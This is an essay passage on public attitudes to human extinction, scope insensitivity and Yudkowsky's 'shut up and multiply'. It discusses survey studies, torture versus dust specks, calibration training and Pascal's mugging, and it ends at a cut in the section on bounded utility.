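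In the main experiment, 1,251 British participants were given a modified version of Parfit's question. This version replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", and replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. It also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

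The researchers randomly assigned people to the basic question or to one of four variations. In the first, the catastrophe killed zebras, because people presumably feel less for a zebra than for a human. In the second, it sterilized people instead of killing them. In the third, the researchers asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its population but not from extinction. In the last, they told participants that any survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

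The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
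| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit had predicted public opinion correctly, and the British results suggest two reasons people hold that opinion. They focus on the immediate victims, so more people find extinction uniquely bad when the victims are zebras or when nobody dies. They also tend not to think about the long run until someone mentions it.

The American replication, with 855 people, found most of the same pattern, but the effect of sterilisation, a rise from 19% to 29%, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). That figure includes a standard correction that makes the test more cautious. Without it, the same counts give p = 0.04. The American data are therefore compatible with a real effect, though probably a smaller one than in Britain.

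Schubert and colleagues also tested 196 Oxford students and 71 people recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups about existential risk. All 71 had named existential risk as their most important cause, and most of them found extinction uniquely bad without being given any description of the future. The researchers suggest that this judgement may motivate people to work on the problem. Involvement in these communities could also lead people to the judgement, since anyone who reads such newsletters has probably come across Parfit's argument.

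In both public samples, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether someone resists the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to agree with Parfit. The paper reports odds ratios of 1.6 in Britain and 1.2 in America, but its British coefficient of 0.15 implies about 1.16, so the 1.6 may be a misprint. The link is weak, and it does not show that careful thought leads people to Parfit's answer, because reflective people may differ in other ways, such as having read more philosophy.

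### Excluded respondents and one-sided prompts

The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order. These were 44 of the 257 British participants who saw the basic question, and 34 of the 99 Oxford students. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Schubert (2018) advised against reading much into such answers, because online surveys always produce some that are hard to understand. This explanation is less convincing for the Oxford students, since a third of them gave such answers. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world, or that the planet would be better off without people.

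Neither opinion is compatible with finding extinction uniquely bad. If the excluded people are all counted as not finding it uniquely bad, the shares for the basic question fall to 19% of the British public, 16% of the American public and 24% of the students, so the students differ little from the public. Among all the British participants who received the reminder, including those originally excluded, 39% found extinction uniquely bad, still about twice the share for the basic question.

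The reminder was one-sided, however. Participants were told what to consider and why extinction differs from near-extinction, and some may have changed their answer because they could guess what the researchers wanted. A fairer test would also remind them how much the victims would suffer. When an audience member asked Schubert about such a version, he replied that the team had not considered one.

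Schubert also conceded that the utopian version was very strong. It changed several things at once, because it made the future long, made it wonderful and guaranteed that the survivors would recover. Recovery matters more than it may seem. Suppose that the future is worth F billion present lives and that humanity has a probability p of recovering after losing 80% of its members. The expected losses are then

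first difference: 6.4 + (1 − p) × F

second difference: 1.6 + p × F.

The second difference is greater only if (2p − 1) × F is more than 4.8. If people think recovery less likely than not, p is below 0.5 and the condition fails however much they value the future, because near-extinction already destroys most of the future's expected value. The basic question did not mention recovery, so some of those who chose the first difference may have shared Parfit's values but doubted that civilisation would recover from the loss of four people in five.

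Others may have doubted that the future would be worth much. Schubert said in his talk that people in an earlier study had expected it to be slightly worse than the present. The Americans in the published survey expected it to be slightly better, but no group's average was close to utopia. He considered this pessimism good news, because information can correct it more easily than it can change a moral conviction.

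### How the public ranks extinction prevention

People can think extinction would be terrible without wanting governments to make preventing it their top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. In each of the three surveys, about two-thirds of respondents said extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. When asked about extinction prevention on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society.

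The result was different when 251 Americans ranked extinction prevention against seven other aims. On average, they placed it sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. But they disagreed unusually widely. The standard deviation for extinction was 2.73, compared with the 2.29 expected if answers were spread evenly over all eight positions, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

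A belief that extinction is almost impossible does not explain the low ranking. The median American put the chance this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30% for prevention to become the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. Most participants in both countries gave a threshold above their own estimate.

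Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower the threshold. Half of a group of 1,000 Americans first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how people divided resources between extinction prevention and five other aims.

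Even the lower threshold is remarkably high. Nobody can demand more than a 100% chance that the city will die. The world has about 8,000 times as many people, so someone whose priorities followed expected deaths would set a threshold for extinction of at most

100% ÷ 8,000 = 0.0125%.

The median answer was about 760 times that. All the victims in this comparison are alive today, so it does not depend on any view about future generations. The gap looks like the scope insensitivity found in surveys about birds and refugees, although some of it may come from people's difficulty with very small percentages. People may also have reasons not to set priorities by expected deaths alone.

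Another experiment tested whether people would give extinction more priority once they understood expected value. About half of 568 Americans took a 10-to-15-minute course with worked examples, including an unlikely volcanic eruption that justified expensive precautions. Of those who took it, 85% solved at least two of three practice problems. Their threshold and priorities were about the same as the untrained group's, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12%. The training therefore left more people believing that extinction was too unlikely to come first.

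Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason for doubt. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favour extinction prevention, the untrained group in this experiment averaged −0.68. The comparison group in the city experiment, which had not read about the city, averaged 0.54. The two experiments were run two months apart on the same survey platform. The gap between these groups is far larger than the effect of either intervention, so the wording or order of the questions may matter a good deal. People who had just imagined a danger that would certainly kill everyone may have been more willing to spend money on preventing it.

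### Neglect of the future and principled disagreement

Some of the public's answers to Parfit's question come from neglect. The reminder contained little that participants could not have worked out themselves, yet it doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. People who change their minds because of a consideration they had overlooked did not have a settled view. Schubert concluded in a blog post, also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, that opinions on the subject may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have thought little about it.

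But half of the British participants who received the reminder still chose the first difference, as did 61% of the Americans. They may have a principled reason. Many people believe that making existing people happy is good, but that creating new happy people is morally neutral. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* (Pettersson, 2013) describes this as the intuition that creating someone is neither good nor bad in itself so long as their well-being falls within a certain range. On such a view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the billions who are never born lose nothing. The first difference is then greater because it involves four times as many deaths.

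If happy future lives count for nothing and miserable ones count against the future, then any future that contains some miserable people is worse than an empty one. Pettersson argues that it is hard to interpret the intuition of neutrality without creating moral reasons of this kind against having descendants. Few people who are drawn to neutrality want to accept such reasons, but Parfit's position has a difficulty of its own, the Repugnant Conclusion.

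The choice has large practical consequences. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people already alive and compares never building superintelligent AI with building it at once. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and that its medical advances would give them 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

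(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. He leaves the calculation that includes future generations for later work. With a long future at stake, delaying the launch to reduce the risk could easily be worth the deaths from old age in the meantime.

It is unclear how many members of the public hold the neutral view. The Americans' average answer about happy people coming into existence fits it, but Coleman and colleagues found that the reasons people endorsed most strongly for calling extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. These are closer to the reasons Parfit expected from people who value science and art. Someone can deny that it is good to create happy people and still think that the end of all knowledge would be worse than any number of deaths.

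Parfit's question is also a poor test of scope insensitivity. Someone who weighs every death equally and gives no weight to the future would judge the first difference four times as great as the second. Someone whose concern grows as slowly as in the experiment on war deaths, with an exponent of 0.32, would judge it about 13 times as great. In the survey, both would answer that the first difference is greater.

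### Whether survival should be the only priority

One can accept Parfit's answer without believing that only survival matters. Bostrom came close to that belief with his maxipok principle, which holds that people acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued against maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026). They agree that the distant future matters enormously, but they think people can also improve it in ways that do not affect whether humanity survives.

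Their main example is a world in which terrorists with engineered viruses have a 1% chance of causing extinction. A strong world government would remove this danger, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 1, the expected values are

without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

with the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

Maxipok favours the government although the expected result is worse. The extra chance of survival adds 0.01, and the lower quality of the future subtracts 0.05.

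MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value. They consider three reasons to expect this. The first is that any society good enough to survive might eventually discover the best way to live, but they reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. The second is that value might have a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would approach, but suffering seems to have no matching limit, so a surviving civilisation could still be very bad. The third is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other likely use. They are agnostic about this, but even if it is true, different groups might divide space among themselves and use their shares well or badly, which would produce futures of every intermediate value.

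They also expect that advanced AI could soon make some decisions permanent, because it could enforce a constitution indefinitely and restore itself from copies if its goals began to drift. Their priorities therefore include not only survival but also the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

Critics who replied to *Against Maxipok*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that it attacks too strong a version of maxipok. Bostrom had called the principle at best "a rule of thumb", which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. One critic thought that most permanent mistakes would cost over 90% of the future's value and so already count as existential catastrophes. Another pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.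 This last reply is persuasive as practical politics, but it does not help a government that has to choose between safety and freedom.

Like MacAskill and Assadi, the survey participants seem to care how good the future would be. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers described a utopia than when they mentioned only a long future, and people who expected a better future thought losing it would be worse.

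### Extinction risk and impatience

The economists Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that even people who care about the future may have less reason to invest in it once they believe it might not arrive. In their model, a given individual dies with yearly probability m, and humanity becomes extinct with yearly probability M. A purely selfish person values a benefit next year at (1 − M) × (1 − m) times the same benefit now, because either event would prevent her from enjoying it.

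If she cares about her descendants as much as herself, and births replace deaths so that the family stays the same size, her own mortality drops out of the calculation and the factor becomes 1 − M. Her descendants can still receive the benefit if she dies, but extinction would kill them too. If she raises her estimate of M from 0.1% to 1% a year, the value she places on a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% of its present worth (0.999⁵⁰) to 61% (0.99⁵⁰).

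Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take extinction risk more seriously will become more impatient, and so less willing to pay for long-term projects, including those that would reduce the risk. The exception is when people believe that a particular measure will work, because they then expect a lower risk once it is in place and become more patient again. This is a large exception, since few people would pay for a measure they expected to fail. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 92% of Americans thought that humanity could take some action that would at least slightly reduce the risk.

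The model is purely theoretical and assumes that the danger stays the same every year, so if the annual risk is M, humanity can expect to last 1/M years. Cutting the annual risk by a tenth of a percentage point then adds about 11 years if it starts at 1%, but only about a tenth of a year if it starts at 10%. A small permanent improvement is therefore worth less in a more dangerous world. The opposite holds for a danger that comes once and then passes. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years, removing a single 10% risk is worth 100 years in expectation, and removing a 1% risk is worth 10. Pessimists about a temporary danger therefore have more reason than optimists to pay to prevent it.

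## Yudkowsky's remedy: multiply instead of relying on feeling

People who compare catastrophes by counting lives have to trust arithmetic over their feelings, because feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in the book chapter he drafted in 2006, and over the next three years he turned it into advice on his blog, with the slogan "shut up and multiply". People have argued about what to multiply, and there is little evidence on whether those who accept the advice make better decisions.

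### Large numbers in the 2008 chapter

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky argues that people are insensitive to scope because a brain cannot release enough neurotransmitters to feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral. If a possible death toll rises from 10 million to 100 million, people do not become ten times as determined to prevent it, because the change only "adds one more zero on paper". He includes himself in this, and ends the chapter by writing that he "cannot feel our future" and can only "try to defend it".

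The evidence does not fully support the biological explanation. In the experiment on war deaths, numbing almost disappeared when people read the losses per day instead of per war, which a shortage of neurotransmitters would not explain. But the advice depends only on the weaker claim that feelings are a poor guide to quantity, and the chapter has good evidence for that. In one study, people rated their support for new airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. Those who read that it would save 150 lives gave it 10.4 on average, while those who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives gave it 13.6. The smaller benefit got more support, presumably because people could easily see that 98% is close to the maximum but had no similar reference point for 150 lives.

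Yudkowsky also thought that death tolls far beyond those of the Spanish flu or the Second World War, and especially human extinction, "seem to trigger a different mode of thinking". When told of an existential risk, people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He argued that they respond this way because people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. Human extinction would include the deaths of their own children, but the phrase "end of the world" reminds them of prophecies and films.

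An experiment in the chapter shows how much the description of an insurance policy can affect what people will pay for it. Business students due to visit Bangkok said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, one group offered $17.19 to cover the flight home, another $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and a third $7.44 for the complete trip, which includes both flights.

Yudkowsky admitted that his evidence for the "different mode" was anecdotal. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues suggest that few people would reply that humanity doesn't deserve to survive, since few respondents called extinction good. The surveys fit better with Yudkowsky's observation that people can discuss extinction with perfect calm, since respondents ranked preventing it low.

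Yudkowsky also warns in the chapter against giving too much weight to the mere mention of a risk. If suggesting an existential risk were enough to shut down a project, or if no calculation could outweigh the suggestion, then "no scientist will ever again make a suggestion, which is worse." A physicist who noticed a remote way for an experiment to go wrong might keep quiet to avoid ending her colleagues' work, and nobody else would check her reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how to solve this problem. He hoped it would help if people who estimate such risks knew about disconfirmation bias, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence.

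### Four hundred lives for certain or a gamble on five hundred

Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* (2007) gives the remedy in its simplest form. Altruists should reason with the part of the brain that handles "those unexciting inky zeroes on paper" and not with the part that reacts to a struggling bird. *Circular Altruism* (2008), which he later shortened for a book under the title *Feeling Moral*, applies this to a choice. A rescuer can save 400 lives for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved by the gamble is

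0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 0 = 450.

Yudkowsky says that most people choose the certain 400, and he calls this foolish. He then describes the same choice in terms of deaths.

| Option | Described as lives saved | Described as deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 400 saved for certain | 100 die for certain | 100 |
| Gamble | 90% chance of saving 500, 10% chance of saving nobody | 90% chance that nobody dies, 10% chance that 500 die | 50 |

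A majority now prefers the gamble. In the first version, saving 400 people feels like a secure gain that would be reckless to risk. In the second, the safe option means condemning 100 people, and a good chance of saving everyone seems worth taking. The essay cites no experiment with these numbers, but the reversal resembles the one in Tversky and Kahneman's well-known 1981 study. A reader pointed out that the two descriptions are equivalent only if exactly 500 people are in danger, which the first doesn't state.

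Someone who changes their answer when the wording changes is inconsistent, but this does not show which answer was wrong. A person who chose the safe option both times would be consistent and still disagree with Yudkowsky. One argument against always choosing the safe option is that gambling saves more people over many emergencies. In 100 independent emergencies, the safe option saves 40,000 people. The gamble saves 45,000 on average, and has less than one chance in a thousand of saving fewer than 40,000.

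Several readers said they would gamble if the emergency kept recurring, but would choose to save 400 lives for certain if it happened only once. Yudkowsky replied in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008) that the right answer is the same in the short run and the long run, and that the long run only makes it easier to see. This matters for existential risk because humanity cannot average its results over many extinctions.

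A better argument for gambling even once is based on each endangered person's chance of survival. If nobody knows which 100 would die under the safe option, each of the 500 has an 80% chance of surviving with it and a 90% chance with the gamble, so all of them would want the rescuer to gamble. If everyone knows who the 100 are, the other 400 would prefer the safe option, and the rescuer would have to settle a conflict of interests.

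The sum also depends on what else is at stake. Skeptic Ink's *Orbital Altruism* (2015) multiplied the numbers by ten and made the people the last hope of the species. The last active human can bring 4,000 frozen colonists safely down from orbit, or take a 90% chance of saving all 5,000 and a 10% chance of losing everyone. Counting only the colonists, the gamble is better by 4,500 to 4,000. Suppose, though, that humanity's future is worth F further lives, and that 4,000 colonists could secure it as well as 5,000. The expected values are then

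safe option: 4,000 + F

gamble: 0.9 × (5,000 + F) = 4,500 + 0.9 × F.

The safe option is better whenever F is more than 5,000. Multiplying therefore implies that someone who values the future even modestly should refuse a gamble that Yudkowsky recommends in the ordinary case.

### Torture and dust specks

The rescuer compares lives with lives, but in *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (30 October 2007), Yudkowsky asked whether many tiny harms can add up to more than one terrible harm. The choice is between one person being tortured for 50 years and 3^^^3 people each getting a barely noticeable dust speck in the eye, with no further effects. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is an exponent tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, which is far larger than any number that describes the physical universe.

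Most readers chose the specks. Robin Hanson thought torture was the obvious answer. Yudkowsky at first withheld his opinion to avoid influencing people, but later said he agreed with Hanson.

In *Circular Altruism*, Yudkowsky defended this answer in small steps, using a googolplex of people instead. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

1. Torturing a googol people for one second less than 50 years is worse than torturing one person for the full 50 years.
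2. Torturing a googol times as many people again, for very slightly less time, is worse still.
3. Each further step makes the harm slightly milder and multiplies the number of victims by a googol, until the harm is only a dust speck.
4. If each outcome is worse than the one before, the specks at the end are worse than the torture at the start.

A googolplex is large enough for this. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, so removing one second at a time would bring the number of victims to 1 followed by about 160 billion zeros. That is tiny compared with a googolplex, which leaves ample room for the last steps from a second of torture down to a speck.

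Anyone who accepts every step and still prefers the specks has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compared such a person to someone who drives from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, and may enjoy the trip but gets nowhere. In principle, a person with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap to an outcome they prefer and end up with the original outcome and less money.

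A commenter on a later repost of *Torture vs. Dust Specks* offered a different argument, which also works with small numbers. Suppose that five people have pain levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding one unit to each gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Adding five units to the first person alone gives 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both outcomes have the same pain levels, distributed among different people, so anyone who cares equally about all five should be indifferent. With a trillion people, a small harm to each can equal an enormous harm to one person, and with trillions more people the small harms are worse. But the argument assumes that pain has a single scale and that a dust speck adds the same amount of pain wherever a person starts on it. People who prefer the specks would probably deny this.

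They can also deny one of Yudkowsky's steps, and hold that beyond a certain severity no number of milder harms is worse. Yudkowsky objected that if grave harms had absolute priority, even a minute chance of one would outweigh any number of trivial harms, so trivial harms would never affect a decision. Yet people who say that no amount of money is worth a life will drive an extra mile to save $10, despite the small risk of a fatal crash. This is a good reply to absolute priority, but it is weaker against someone who thinks specks matter in ordinary decisions and only denies that preventing them could ever justify torturing an innocent person. The driver accepts a small risk for her own benefit, while the torture victim gains nothing.

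Each additional speck might instead count for less than the last, so that their total badness approaches a ceiling below that of torture. This view is consistent, but it implies that how bad one person's speck is depends on how many strangers have one. Yudkowsky rejected such dependence, arguing that the value of saving one life should not change with the number of people on the other side of the planet. A ceiling would also make scope insensitivity morally correct, since adding more specks would eventually make almost no difference.

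Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defended Yudkowsky's answer in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, quoting the critic Émile Torres, who had cited that answer against Yudkowsky. A commenter on the post objected that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are "a trillion isolated events" that nobody experiences together. Taken literally, the objection also implies that two tortures are no worse than one, since no single person suffers both, and few people who reject adding up the specks would accept that.

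Yudkowsky's critic Paul Gowder pointed out that the case for adding up harms rests on intuition as much as the case against it. Yudkowsky agreed that there is nothing else to argue from, but he considered intuitions about quantity especially unreliable. He cited an Israeli experiment in which people gave far more towards treating one sick child than towards treating a group of eight that included the child, although the total cost was the same. Such results give more reason to distrust the immediate preference for specks than to trust a principle about addition at numbers like 3^^^3, where nobody has any experience to test it against. One early commenter reasonably distrusted every answer that seemed obvious to him at that scale.

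The dispute matters less for existential risk than its fame suggests. Someone who would always choose the specks can still judge that 8 billion deaths are far worse than a million, because that only requires adding up harms of the same kind. Adding up very different harms matters more when people weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit against something certain.

### Making the advice bearable

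A person who took the slogan literally would compare every small kindness with the best use of the same minute. Yudkowsky's *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009) offers a way to avoid this. "Fuzzies" are the warm feelings that come from helping, and "utilons" are units of good done. Yudkowsky once noticed that a stranger's car boot was open and knocked on the door to say so. It was hardly the best use of his time by his own standards, but it restored his willpower, so he counted it as a selfish good deed and felt no guilt.

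Yudkowsky advises a new billionaire to buy warm feelings, status and good outcomes separately, each where it is cheapest. For warm feelings, she should anonymously give $10,000 to a struggling student who is about to drop out. For status, she should give $100,000 to a fashionable prize and boast about it for years. The rest should go to whichever charity does the most expected good per dollar, chosen "with absolute cold-blooded calculation". She should spend at least 20 times as much on this calculated giving as on warm feelings, which he calls a 5% overhead for staying altruistic. People with less money can get warm feelings by volunteering at a soup kitchen or holding doors open.

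This builds on the warm-glow explanation of the bird survey, since people can satisfy the feeling cheaply and then use figures to decide about the rest. Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, welcomed the compromise on similar grounds. He thought utilitarians should in theory maximise the expected value of all their donations, but this might be too much to ask of people with "tribal motivations and finite empathy". Yudkowsky's only evidence that the separation works was his own experience, and he warned that other people might differ.

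Nate Soares, who later ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed people who worry that they do not care enough in *On caring* (2014). He describes the feeling of concern as a gauge, the "care-o-meter", which was built for a community of about 150 people and cannot go high enough for billions. He thinks famous altruists have gauges no better than other people's, but have learned to distrust them and switch to "manual control", much as brave people act while still afraid.

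Soares illustrates this with a student, Daniel, who hears about an oil spill. Daniel imagines one oiled bird at his feet and decides he would spend three minutes or $3 to save it. Then he multiplies by the thousands of birds affected and gets at least two months of hard work or $50,000. The two figures roughly agree, because $50,000 at $3 a bird would save about 16,700 birds, and washing that many at three minutes each would take 833 hours, or about two months at 14 hours a day.

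Daniel does not give the $50,000. He realises that, by the same reasoning, hunger, disease and the future of civilisation matter even more, and that he cannot spare three minutes for a bird after all. He still leaves most problems alone, but now because there are too many rather than because they do not feel like his. Soares did not want readers to feel guilty about this, since he considered guilt a poor long-term motive.

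The story also exposes a weakness in the method. Daniel abandoned his valuation of one bird after multiplying it, so it was not a fixed quantity that he could safely scale up. He could equally have started from the total and divided. A shopper in Atlanta who offered $80 for 200,000 birds could conclude that each was worth 0.04 cents to her. By February 2010 LessWrong had a post called *Shut Up and Divide?*. Multiplication makes a person's valuations of one bird and of many birds agree, but deciding which of the two to change requires a separate argument. For human lives, most people would keep the high value of a single life, which is why Soares's argument is more persuasive about people than about birds.

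Some readers think the gauge is less faulty than Soares claims. *On 'On Caring'*, a respectful reply by another LessWrong contributor, finds a thriving society of 10,000 people more appealing than a dysfunctional one of a million. A person with that preference does not think that value grows with the number of people, so her gauge is not broken. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the gauge as a safety device, arguing that people who learn to override their feelings because of an essay lose a way of noticing that they trust its author too much.

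### Whether training works

The best evidence in Yudkowsky's chapter that people can learn to judge numbers better comes from research on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to estimate quantities such as American egg production by giving a range they were 98% sure contained the answer. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it did so in 426 of 1,000 answers. In a second experiment, people answered one set of questions, saw their scores, heard a long explanation of calibration and then answered a new set. The share of true values outside their ranges fell from 34% to 19%, slightly less than half of the way to the ideal 2%.

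Multiplication depends on calibration, because any error in the probability carries through to the product. In another study, people who gave odds of at least a million to one that they were right were wrong a tenth of the time. They had underestimated the chance of error by a factor of at least 100,000. Yudkowsky admitted to a similar mistake. He had once given a 90% chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. By the time he wrote the chapter, he considered this "complete gibberish" because he could not say where the numbers had come from.

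But the experiment tested probability judgements, not scope insensitivity, and its training relied on feedback. Alpert and Raiffa could check an answer about egg production against the actual figure, but nobody can look up how much a million lives are worth. If a forecast of extinction proved correct, nobody would be left to learn from it.

Warning people about a bias may achieve nothing without such feedback. The chapter describes a study of hindsight in which people judged whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Only 24% of those given just the information available beforehand thought so, compared with 57% of those who also knew that the flood had happened. In a third group, who were explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% judged the city negligent. Knowledge can even make reasoning worse. In experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, politically knowledgeable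 students were more prone to biased reasoning about gun control and affirmative action because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked.

Two experiments have come close to testing the remedy, and neither is encouraging. Explaining the identifiable-victim effect to donors did not make them more generous to statistical victims, and Coleman and colleagues' short course on expected value did not raise the priority people gave to extinction prevention. Neither result rules out an effect from years of reading and discussion.

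The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit from the rationalist community, specialises in longer training and runs four-day workshops. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared participants' survey answers shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. They reported being happier, more conscientious and more satisfied with their work. The study had no control group, so some of them might have improved anyway, and people who had benefited may have been more willing to return the second survey.

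The survey also tested four reasoning errors and found no significant improvement in any. Each question went to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody could benefit from having seen it. Splitting the participants left samples too small to detect three of the errors even before the training. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. The share who solved it rose from 34% to 43% (p = 0.31). With about 60 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26.

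LessWrong readers did about as well on this puzzle. In a 2012 survey, 46% answered correctly, compared with 14% in the original psychological study. Readers with closer ties to the site also showed less bias on several other questions in the survey. The site may have taught them to reason better, but it may also attract people who like puzzles, and keen members may have answered more carefully.

None of the four tests in the CFAR study measured scope insensitivity, and Keys noted that the accuracy of participants' beliefs was not a focus. CFAR had also run a small randomised trial in 2012. Its staff did not write up the results promptly because they thought the trial was too small to be informative, but they later called that decision a mistake. CFAR's 2017 report relied on surveys and interviews of former participants about their impact on the world. No published experiment appears to test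 whether people who have practised "shut up and multiply" respond more strongly to the number of lives at stake, or make better decisions about existential risk.

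## Pascal's mugging and the problem of very small probabilities

Anyone who multiplies probabilities by lives has to decide what to do when the probability is tiny and the number of lives is enormous. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself in October 2007, in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. That number has one more arrow than the one in the dust-speck problem. Almost everyone would keep the five dollars, but it is hard to explain why multiplying probabilities by lives doesn't favour paying.

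The name comes from Blaise Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is a good reason to believe in God. Yudkowsky thought the wager was easy to answer because there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and the infinite rewards they offer cancel out. The mugger's number is finite, so this answer works less neatly against him.

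### Why doubting the mugger is not enough

The mugger is almost certainly lying, but that may not be enough reason to refuse him. It depends on how unlikely his story is. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability. Each additional bit that a computer program needs to specify a hypothesis halves that probability, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

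This penalty can deal with a mugger whose threat is small enough. Suppose he threatens a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people. A full description of his story would have to include the universe he comes from, his computer and his motives, and could easily take more than 332 bits. Since 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the expected number of deaths would then be at most one.

If he threatens a googolplex people instead, the story is hardly any longer, but the number has grown from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10 raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. To offset that, the description would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic who gives the story a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, which is about three million. The expected number of deaths is then

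10^(−3,000,000) × 10^(10¹⁰⁰) = 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 3,000,000).

Subtracting three million from a googol makes almost no difference, so the threat is about as bad as before. 3^^^^3 is far larger than a googolplex, but a short program can specify it. In general, as a description gets longer, the payoff it can specify grows much faster than the penalty for its length.

The problem arises even without a mugger, because a person who calculates expected value has to add up all the possibilities, including ones nobody has mentioned. As the descriptions of these possibilities get longer, their probabilities fall, but the largest payoffs they can describe rise faster, so the sum does not converge. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky explained that he had meant to pose this problem but had failed to make it clear. He worried that an AI might act on such a calculation when a person would dismiss it.

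Several readers of the original post suggested that the mugger might be just as likely to kill the people if he were paid, so the two possibilities cancel. This works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. The mugger's threat is at least slight evidence that he will do what he says, and even a tiny difference between the probabilities becomes overwhelming when multiplied by 3^^^^3. Another reader pointed out that anyone who pays can expect more muggers. This is a good practical reason to refuse, but it does not show where the calculation goes wrong, because losing all one's money is still trivial compared with the expected deaths.

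The best-known philosophical version is Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which a mugger offers Pascal a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness, assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and leaves with Pascal's wallet. Yudkowsky thought that 10¹⁸ was too small to cause the problem, because he would readily give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers.

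### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

One answer is bounded utility, which puts a ceiling on how good or bad any outcome can be. Suppose that no outcome can be worse than the loss of a trillion lives, and that the mugger has one chance in 10²⁰ of telling the truth. His threat then counts for at most

10⁻²⁰ × 10¹² = 10⁻⁸ lives,

however many arrows he adds. A ceiling also makes the sum over all possibilities settle on a finite value.

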